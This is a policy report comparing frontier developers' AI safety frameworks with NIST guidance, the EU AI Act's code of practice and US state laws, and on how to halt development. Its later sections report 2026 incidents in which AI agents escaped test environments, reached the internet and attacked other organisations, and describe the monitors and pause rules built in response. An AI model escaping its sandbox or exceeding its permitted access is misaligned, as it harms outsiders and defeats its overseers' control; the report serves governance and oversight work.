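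Meta, Microsoft and xAI set their thresholds in different ways. Meta's framework of February 2025 considers whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophic outcome through cyber attacks or chemical or biological weapons. If it would, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the outcome, Meta does not release it. This is a marginal-risk threshold, so whether a model crosses it depends partly on whether other companies have equally dangerous models. Microsoft's framework of the same month rates models from low to critical on weapons, cyber attack and autonomy, and the company promises to pause if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. xAI's framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and lie less than half the time on a standard test of honesty.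 The limit on restricted requests is easy to check, but it measures how well the safeguard works rather than the harm that could result. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have better than even odds of success after 14 tries.

### Comparing the frameworks with MAP 1.5

The table compares the three main frameworks on the elements that Barrett and colleagues ask for under MAP 1.5.

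| Element of MAP 1.5 in the Berkeley profile | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers development as well as deployment | Partly: safeguards and risk reports cover internal use, but duties to delay depend on competitors | Yes, at Critical | Partly: security applies to weights before release |
| States how probable the harm must be | No | No | No |
| States how severe the harm must be | Only for novel weapons | Yes | No figure |
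| Reflects society's notions of unacceptable risk | Company's own definition, with outside review of some reports | Company's own definition, with advice from outside experts | Company's own definition |
| Margin of safety | No fixed size | No fixed size, but acts when it cannot rule a level out | Tests meant to give early warning |
| Disallowed uses | Separate usage policy | Separate usage policies | Separate usage policy |

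The companies' definitions of severity show why society's views of what is tolerable matter. OpenAI would count an attack that killed 5,000 people as severe harm. Anthropic uses COVID-19, which killed millions, as its yardstick for novel weapons. Most people would probably consider harm on either scale intolerable, but neither company has published evidence that it consulted the public.

Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decisions in most cases.

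Anthropic's policy also considers benefits in a way that the Berkeley researchers would probably reject. In each risk report, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, which leaves open the possibility of accepting a very large risk for a very large benefit. For Raman and colleagues, no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, so a company would first decide whether the risk was intolerable and weigh the benefits only if it wasn't. A company that wants its threshold to be a real limit should check it before considering benefits.

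Anthropic adopted a margin of safety, as the Berkeley profile recommends, but later dropped it. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between a model that passed the tests and one that would be dangerous. In its record of past policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. In October 2024, it replaced the sixfold buffer with a general duty to estimate informally how much further research would improve a model's test results.

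The difficulty of predicting how fast capabilities will grow is a serious practical objection to numerical margins, but it was a reason for a larger margin, not for having no number. A developer in the same position could keep a rough buffer and record that it was rough.

Anthropic now builds some caution into its safeguards instead. In its September 2026 system card, it reported choosing a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, which meant blocking some harmless requests. Two months later, according to Help Net Security, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 60% fewer cyber blocks, and Anthropic claimed that the safeguards were just as robust. Blocks would fall whether the classifiers had become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones or Anthropic had accepted more risk, so customers cannot tell from the number of blocks whether the margin has shrunk.

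The frameworks mostly don't cover disallowed uses. Anthropic and the other developers cover these in general usage policies for their customers, and Anthropic's safeguards include catching people who break its policy. Someone working through MAP 1.5 therefore has to collect a developer's answer from at least two documents, which different teams may revise at different times.

The frameworks' biggest strength is that they describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Neither NIST nor the Berkeley profile specifies what a dangerous chemistry model looks like or which protections it needs. A small developer could quickly adapt Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, but it would have more trouble determining whether its model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will decide this, and the Future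 of Life Institute found no clear link between OpenAI's levels and specific tests.

### What the frameworks leave out

The frameworks cover far fewer harms than the profiles do. None of the three main frameworks has a threshold for discrimination, toxic content or socioeconomic disruption, which are among the eight categories that Raman and colleagues recommend. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control.

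OpenAI's exclusions follow from its criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a capability counts only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Discrimination in lending is plausible and measurable, but it existed before AI, usually builds up over many decisions and can often be corrected. Job losses would fail the criteria for similar reasons, however many people they affected.

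Developers have good reason to set thresholds for only some risks. A company that applied the same procedures to biased adverts and to pandemics would probably handle both badly, and Anthropic notes that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. But readers may mistake the list of thresholds for a complete account of what the company considers unacceptable. The Berkeley profile calls for limits on significant harms as well as catastrophic ones, so a developer could adopt Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework in full and still not satisfy MAP 1.5.

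This matters even more to an organisation that buys a model. A bank that uses a general-purpose model to help assess loan applications might find strict limits on bioweapons and automated research in its supplier's framework, but nothing about how unequal its loan decisions could be before it had to stop using the model. The bank has to set that threshold itself, for instance by using the range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the ratio between groups' outcomes, which Raman and colleagues suggest as a rough sign of little disparity.

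The frameworks are also hard to match with NIST's. Anthropic does not mention NIST or the AI RMF in its 21-page policy, or use the terms "risk tolerance" or "go/no-go". A company that relies on a developer's framework to show that it follows NIST's therefore has to do the matching itself. Anthropic's thresholds would belong under MAP 1.5 and its risk reports under MANAGE 1.1. The residual-risk test in MEASURE 2.6 would be the hardest to match, because Anthropic promises to analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards but does not state how much would be too much.

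## What the EU code of practice and US state laws require

Developers wrote their safety frameworks as voluntary policies and could change them largely at will. The European Union and several US states have since attached legal duties to such documents, so a company may now have to justify its thresholds to a regulator.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, because so many people use them or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

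Article 55 doesn't specify how much systemic risk is too much, and neither does the NIST framework. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) partly addresses this. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the code, and companies that sign it agree to follow a procedure for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable.

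### The risks every signatory must assess

Signatories to the safety chapter must assess four risks for each model with systemic risk:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for an attacker to get started.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
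- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A company that took its list of risks from NIST's Generative AI Profile would have to add loss of control, and one that copied a leading developer's main safety policy would probably have to add manipulation.

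The four risks are a minimum. Each signatory also considers possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decides which of them are systemic for its model. Examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power. A bank worried about unequal lending decisions might find something useful in its supplier's risk assessment, but only if the supplier classified discrimination as a systemic risk of its model.

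### From tiers to a decision

The signatory first writes a framework that describes how it will judge risk. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy within five business days. It then works through the following steps for each risk:

1. It develops scenarios for how the harm might happen, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
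2. It defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk described in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justifies why this method ensures that it is.
4. It applies the tiers to the model with a safety margin.
5. It proceeds with development, release or use only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall systemic risk acceptable.

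Suppose the invented developer from the earlier example runs an uplift study to measure how many points its model adds to novices' scores at any one stage of a biological attack. It might define three tiers: under 5 points, 5 to 15 points, and over 15 points. Models in the middle tier would need filters and monitoring, and those in the top tier would go only to vetted laboratories.

The new model adds 11 points in the study, with a plausible range of 8 to 14. The developer expects users to find better ways to prompt the model after release, which could add another 3 points. The best estimate puts the model in the middle tier. A margin that covers the top of the range and the later improvements raises the figure to 17, so the developer should treat the model as if it were in the top tier.

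This margin serves the purposes of both the margin in NIST's draft on misuse and the one in the Berkeley profile. It must account for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment and the possibility that attackers will bypass the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues say only that its size should be appropriate for the risk.

The code requires a tier that the model has not reached. The invented developer's model may have reached the third tier, so the developer would also have to add a fourth. The requirement makes developers think about the next danger before it arrives. But a developer could still reach its highest tier, add another above it and carry on, provided that it could justify the risk as acceptable.

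Developers can use risk estimates in their tiers, but every tier has to refer to capabilities. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that a signatory can satisfy the code without expressing its risk tolerance as a probability.

A signatory may also estimate probability and severity in words, recording that an outcome is "unlikely" and its impact "high". If the team with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack did this, the AI Office could not tell whether the team's estimate was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The office could still ask how the team had measured the model's capabilities, because the tiers have to be measurable even when the risk estimates are not numerical.

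### Evidence for the decision

Samwald and colleagues give more detail on testing than on the acceptable level of risk. Evaluators should try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario would, and use techniques that reduce the chance of sandbagging. If the decision depends on safeguards, evaluators should test them under attack. At least 20 business days is suitable for most kinds of evaluation.

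Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer that finds none must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. In the example, the developer might widen its plausible range from 8–14 points to 6–16, which would put the model in the top tier even before allowing for later improvements.

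A new model qualifies for the exemption for similar models if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer knows of no other reason to expect more risk. The developer can ignore small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result.

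This rule is better than letting a developer compare each model with whatever its rivals have just released, because a developer can't use a reckless competitor's model as a reference without enough information to assess it fully. Some drift is still possible, since a developer could ignore a small gain in one model and then, if that model had completed the assessment, use it as the reference for the next.

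Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a model report that justifies its decision to release the model. The report describes the safety margin, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and any role outsiders played in the decision. The conditions are especially useful to a regulator. For example, if the signatory wrote that the risk was acceptable "as long as the filters block 95% of dangerous requests", a later test showing 80% would be enough to reopen the decision.

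### What the code leaves to the provider

| Question | What the code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | Four risks, and a process for finding others | Which other risks are systemic |
| What the tiers look like | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one not yet reached | The number of tiers and where each begins |
| How to estimate risk | Both probability and severity | Whether to use words or numbers |
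| How much risk is acceptable | The provider must write and justify its criteria | The level for each risk and for all of them together |
| How much margin to leave | Three kinds of uncertainty to consider | The size |
| Whether to proceed | Only if the risk is acceptable | Whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose how much risk to accept and that this may vary. It argues that defining the criteria in advance stops a provider from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This is mostly right, but a provider can update its framework as long as it records how and why it made the change and gives the AI Office the new version. A provider under pressure could therefore raise its tolerance a few weeks before a launch, though this would leave a record that the AI Office could question.

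The requirement to judge the overall risk goes beyond what developers usually do. But Samwald and colleagues give no method for combining the risks, and it is hard to see how a developer would add the risk of a manipulated election to that of a pandemic. The developer could at least explain whether one safeguard protects against several risks, because its failure would raise all of them at once.

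### How the second draft differed

An earlier version of the code came closer to requiring an unacceptable-risk threshold. Under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024, signatories had to set a tier for each risk at which they would consider it unacceptable, at least without suitable safeguards. The draft suggested a target of 100% for the share of risks with such a tier. Where possible, signatories would define their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" and follow any AI Office guidance on which level to treat as unacceptable.

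The final code has no common scale for risk. Such a scale could have supplied much of what the profiles lack by letting a regulator see, for example, that one company tolerated twice as much biological risk as another. The code also doesn't require signatories to label any tier unacceptable, so a signatory could list four tiers, each with its own safeguards, and never identify a level at which no safeguard would be enough.

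The final rule on proceeding, however, is firm. Signatories "will only proceed" with development, release or use if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the signatory must take measures to make and keep them acceptable before proceeding. As necessary, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Neither NIST's MANAGE 1.1 nor the Berkeley profile contains a binding rule of this kind.

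The draft had a separate commitment on development and deployment decisions, and it required the model report to contain "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the decision to deploy. Signatories could justify deployment by, for example, showing that safeguards had reduced the risk below the unacceptable tier. The draft also encouraged them to consider a model's potential benefits, but the final list of reasons to report does not.

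An ideal code would have kept both the draft's explicit line and the final rule. Under the final code, a signatory has a strict duty not to cross a limit that it may describe in fairly general terms. The AI Office could still press a signatory to identify the limit, since the signatory has to justify why its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable.

Two smaller changes made during drafting also affect comparisons between a company's older documents and the final code. The final code no longer requires every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but still lists it as an example to consider. It also calls for an "appropriate" safety margin instead of a "considerable" one. "Appropriate" is weaker, though the final margin also covers the failure of safeguards.

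### Who has signed, and what signing does

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develop large models in China, are not on the list either.

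The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies follow the procedure for accepting risk, because the safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it wrote that they had assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the limit of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to update it.

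The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, though signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show by other means that it meets the same duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

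A non-signatory could offer a NIST profile as part of its evidence, but it would probably need more. Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a company that had documented only a "moderate" tolerance would struggle to explain how it decided its mitigation was sufficient. Article 55 does not itself require tiers, so the company could in principle justify a different method.

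### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, the rules become enforceable in August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Office of Cyprus, 2025).

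The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August. One set concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

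After incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said both companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had occurred in Europe.

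According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. None of the reported questions was about whether a company had accepted too much risk. That order is natural for an investigation, because a regulator has to know what happened before it can decide whether a company's criteria should have prevented it.

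In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a fine.

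The cases could settle whether the duties cover a model that a company is still testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The code's rule on proceeding also covers development.

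If the Commission won that argument, a signatory would need acceptance criteria that worked before release. A loss-of-control tier based on what customers might do with a model would be little help if the model had already attacked another company during a test. The developer would need to set a limit on a measurable warning sign, such as the share of test runs in which an agent leaves its permitted environment.

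Virkkunen said in AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (2026) that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This rule is simpler and stricter than the code, which lets a company sell a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Her rule would also give companies a reason to stop describing their models' dangers candidly.

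The AI Office's limited ability to check companies' claims is a bigger problem. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, and to impose fines or order removal from the market if necessary. The chairs of the code had already called in 2025 for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

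### California and New York

Unlike the code and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, US state laws give figures for the severity of harm. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain other serious conduct without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

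The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a similar definition of "critical harm", with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But it prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, apparently without the ban.

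| Law | Severity of harm | Likelihood | Deploying despite the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material", with no figure | No ban; the developer describes how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable", with no figure | Banned |
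| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Apparently the same as California | No figure | Apparently no ban |

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many descriptions of the act date from 2025, so developers should check the consolidated text before relying on the figure of 100 or the ban.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows tiered thresholds but doesn't set them. Developers must follow their published frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A threshold that a company wrote voluntarily can therefore become enforceable, which gives companies a reason to write it clearly but also to promise less.

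The severity figures would help a developer set the severity half of an unacceptable-risk threshold. It could take "more than 50 people" as its floor and then choose a maximum yearly probability. Without that probability, a developer can't tell from the figures when to stop. An attack that kills 5,000 people is far above the severity figure, but whether the team's 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to one is a "material" risk would still be open to argument.

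An attack that killed 200 people would fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm but could be catastrophic under California's SB 53. Companies whose main policy sets a higher threshold than SB 53 need a second assessment for California.

SB 53 also sets a useful baseline by excluding model outputs when the information is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's output on the ground that a rival's model provides the same information. This is close to a fixed baseline from before AI.

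Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits. Audits could make a developer's promises more credible, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can only report whether the company followed it. If the framework allowed a 5% yearly chance of a mass poisoning, a company that kept the risk just under 5% would pass.

### Where NIST documents gain legal weight

NIST's documents are voluntary, but state laws can give companies a reason to use them. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The clause does not name NIST. The AI RMF and its profiles are obvious documents to cite, though they are arguably guidance rather than standards.

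A profile that gives no number for risk tolerance could probably satisfy this clause, because the developer has to describe its approach to incorporating standards, and such a profile is still a recognised source of good practice. The separate clause on thresholds is harder to satisfy with a profile alone. A developer that wrote only that it followed MAP 1.5 and had documented its risk tolerance would not have explained how it defines or assesses a threshold for dangerous capabilities. It could fix this by stating a capability threshold and describing the tests, without giving a probability.

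Texas gives NIST a more direct role. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain AI practices, such as developing a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management framework.

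Here, too, a company could probably qualify without a numerical threshold, since the Generative AI Profile doesn't include one. The meaning of "substantially complies" is less clear, because the profile's actions are only suggestions. A company that ignored the suggested plan for halting a system with unacceptable risk would have a weaker case than one that had a plan but no numerical threshold.

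The defence also has limited relevance to catastrophic risk, because the Texas bans mostly depend on what a company intended, while an unacceptable-risk threshold is meant to stop a company that intends no harm. A developer could comply with the profile, qualify for the defence and still release a model that most people would find intolerably risky.

Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, NIST could change what Texas companies need to do without a new vote in Texas. If NIST added an explicit unacceptable-risk threshold to the profile under MAP 1.5, a company that wanted to rely on the profile would have good reason to adopt one. If NIST removed the suggested halting plan, the company would have less reason to keep it.

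## Deciding to halt development or deployment

A threshold protects people only if work stops when a system crosses it. The NIST framework advises that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed", but it doesn't explain how. To follow this advice, a company has to decide what triggers a halt, who may order one, which activities stop, how to withdraw a system that people already use, and what evidence would allow work to restart.

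OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training, tests or releases in 2026. Organizations can use the companies' published accounts to check a halting procedure against real decisions, including some that went badly.

### From one sentence to a procedure

NIST's documents and the Berkeley profile cover parts of every step, but they do not give instructions that a person on duty could carry out.

| Step | What NIST and the Berkeley profile provide | What the organisation has to add |
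|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Examples of unacceptable risk, and advice to write criteria for deactivation | The test result or event that counts, and a rule for unclear evidence |
| Authority | Executives are responsible for risk decisions; staff escalate to a risk management authority | Who may stop work alone, and who may overrule them |
| Scope | "Development and deployment" | Which of training, testing, internal use, release and tool access stop |
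| Withdrawal | A communication plan covering reasons, removal of access and alternatives | Deadlines, the order of steps and a fallback |
| Restart | Risks are "sufficiently managed" | A test, and a person to judge the result |

Suppose the hypothetical developer from the earlier calculation has released its model. To stay within its limit, the developer needs safeguards that remove at least 80% of the added risk of biological attacks, and it aims for 90% to leave a margin. An obvious trigger for a halt is a poor result on a monthly test in which staff attack the filters. If the filters remove less than 80% of the added risk, the developer suspends the model's answers on biology.

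Many results will be less clear than that, so the developer also needs a rule for uncertain cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a good one. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The teams therefore pause when they are unsure, whereas under most procedures work continues until somebody proves there is a problem.

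Fortune (2026) described this as an automatic pause, but according to OpenAI, its staff do the pausing. The pause could therefore be delayed if the alarm goes off in the middle of the night or if the people on duty are reluctant to interrupt an expensive run. OpenAI later automated part of the process. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), under a policy of 18 November, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

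A developer could reasonably let one engineer on duty stop a run for a day but require a committee to restart it. A mistaken restart could do far more damage than the loss of a day's computing. Under OpenAI's rule, the research team whose run would stop shares the decision with the safety and security teams, but the published rule doesn't cover disagreements among them. A smaller company could avoid this problem by letting any one of the teams pause the work.

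Developers need to treat decisions to dismiss a warning as carefully as decisions to halt development or deployment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings. A developer could also require two people to sign each dismissal.

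The right scope depends on how the harm would happen:

- Withdrawing a model from the public prevents misuse by customers, but not harm by a model that employees still use.
- Removing tools, such as internet access and the ability to run code, limits what an agent can do while leaving it able to answer questions.
- Ending internal use protects the company's own systems, though it may also hold up staff who use the model to find security flaws.
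- Stopping training keeps the next version from becoming more capable, but it does nothing about the versions that already exist.
- Stopping tests makes sense when the tests themselves can hurt outsiders, as they did in 2026, but the company needs test results to know when to restart.

For a biological-risk threshold based on customer misuse, the hypothetical developer could suspend public access and keep training, provided that it protected the model's weights. For an agent that ignores its limits, it would be better to start by restricting its tools and internal use, because delaying release would not change what the agent does inside the company.

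Halting in a "safe manner" mostly concerns people who have come to depend on the system. A hospital whose triage software disappears overnight may lose patients because of the halt. The Generative AI Profile's communication plan is a good start, but a company would also need an order of events, for instance:

1. Switch off the dangerous function at once for everyone outside a small vetted group.
2. Move other users to an older model or a manual process within a stated number of hours.
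3. Bring agents to a safe stopping point and reverse any half-finished actions.
4. Tell customers and regulators the reason, and keep the logs for investigators.

People deciding to halt a model can easily forget about agents that are halfway through a task. If the monitor for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may get to review the action before continuing. If a company's own software calls the model, the task stops, so a business that uses Astra to process payments needs a plan for a payment run that ends partway through. Developers cannot halt open-weight models in these ways because they cannot take back the weights after release.

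The restart condition should be stricter than the trigger. If the invented developer stopped when its filters fell below 80% and restarted as soon as they returned to 80%, ordinary variation between tests could force it to stop again the next month. It should restart at 90%. Assuming that blocking nine attacks in ten removes 90% of the risk, testers would have to see 29 independent attacks fail in a row to be 95% confident that the filters had reached 90%, and they would need a longer test if any attack succeeded. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should judge the result.

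### Promises to stop and their exceptions

In developers' frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, the usual reason to halt is inadequate safeguards. Meta also promises to stop work on any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known promise to halt development. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 of its policy replaced that promise with a narrower one, under which Anthropic would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also added regular risk reports, a published roadmap of safety goals and more outside review.

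Anthropic had several reasons for the change. It doesn't think it can promise the strictest safeguards, such as security that could resist a well-resourced state, on its own. People at the company also believed that some old requirements were distorting its safety work. And the old promise had always been weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Many readers had still taken it as a promise to stop regardless of what other developers did.

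The main argument against halting is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals continue, careless developers set the pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader version of this argument in November. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he gave no test for deciding this.

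Critics can fairly reply that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. A company with a long lead can pause without falling behind. Managers are under the most pressure to accept a weak safeguard when rivals are close, which is when Anthropic's exception applies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, makes a similar criticism of an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It argues that the company would never have to keep the pledge because at least one rival would always refuse.

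The disagreement is about how much a halt would change what rivals do. Suppose the careful developer's model adds 0.002 attacks a year and a careless rival's adds 0.01. If the careful developer halts, the total falls from 0.012 to 0.010. Its halt would make the world more dangerous only if it caused the rival's model to become more than 20% riskier, perhaps because the rival no longer felt any pressure to match its safeguards. That is possible, but a company that relies on this claim should publish its estimate of the effect. The claim is harder to believe for a partial halt, such as withholding one dangerous function, which would weaken the developer's competitive position much less.

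OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its safeguards after a rival's poorly protected release. When several companies have such exceptions, one careless release can loosen the rules at all of them, and each release under the looser rules may then justify another. An expiry date would slow this down. If an exception lapsed after 90 days, the company would have to show that the rival's model was still available and unprotected.

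Both companies have also signed the EU code, under which they may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. A regulator could reasonably ask them to show that the risk was acceptable regardless of what their competitors had done.

### Six halts in 2026

The table lists the main halts that OpenAI and Anthropic made from the summer onwards.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting | Threshold or judgement? |
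|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research and training, July to August | Agents broke into another company's systems; early evidence of Astra's abilities | Research runs with tools; training of models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks for most of the training; until 28 August for the largest run | New security controls and more evidence of alignment | Judgement after an incident |
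| OpenAI, Astra, 7 August | The company could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | 25 days until OpenAI judged the model fit for release | Each piece of work had to meet the controls | Threshold written in advance |
| Anthropic, tests and training, summer | Models gained unauthorised access to real systems | Cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some environments | Real-time monitoring, with manual review for some environments | Judgement after an incident |
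| OpenAI, training, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after OpenAI attacked its own defences | Judgement after an incident |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The planned public release | No end date | Apparently none published | Judgement before release |
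| Anthropic, next model, November | A decision to require higher standards | The start of training; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress | Judgement without an incident |

Only the Astra halt followed from a threshold that a company had written in advance.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

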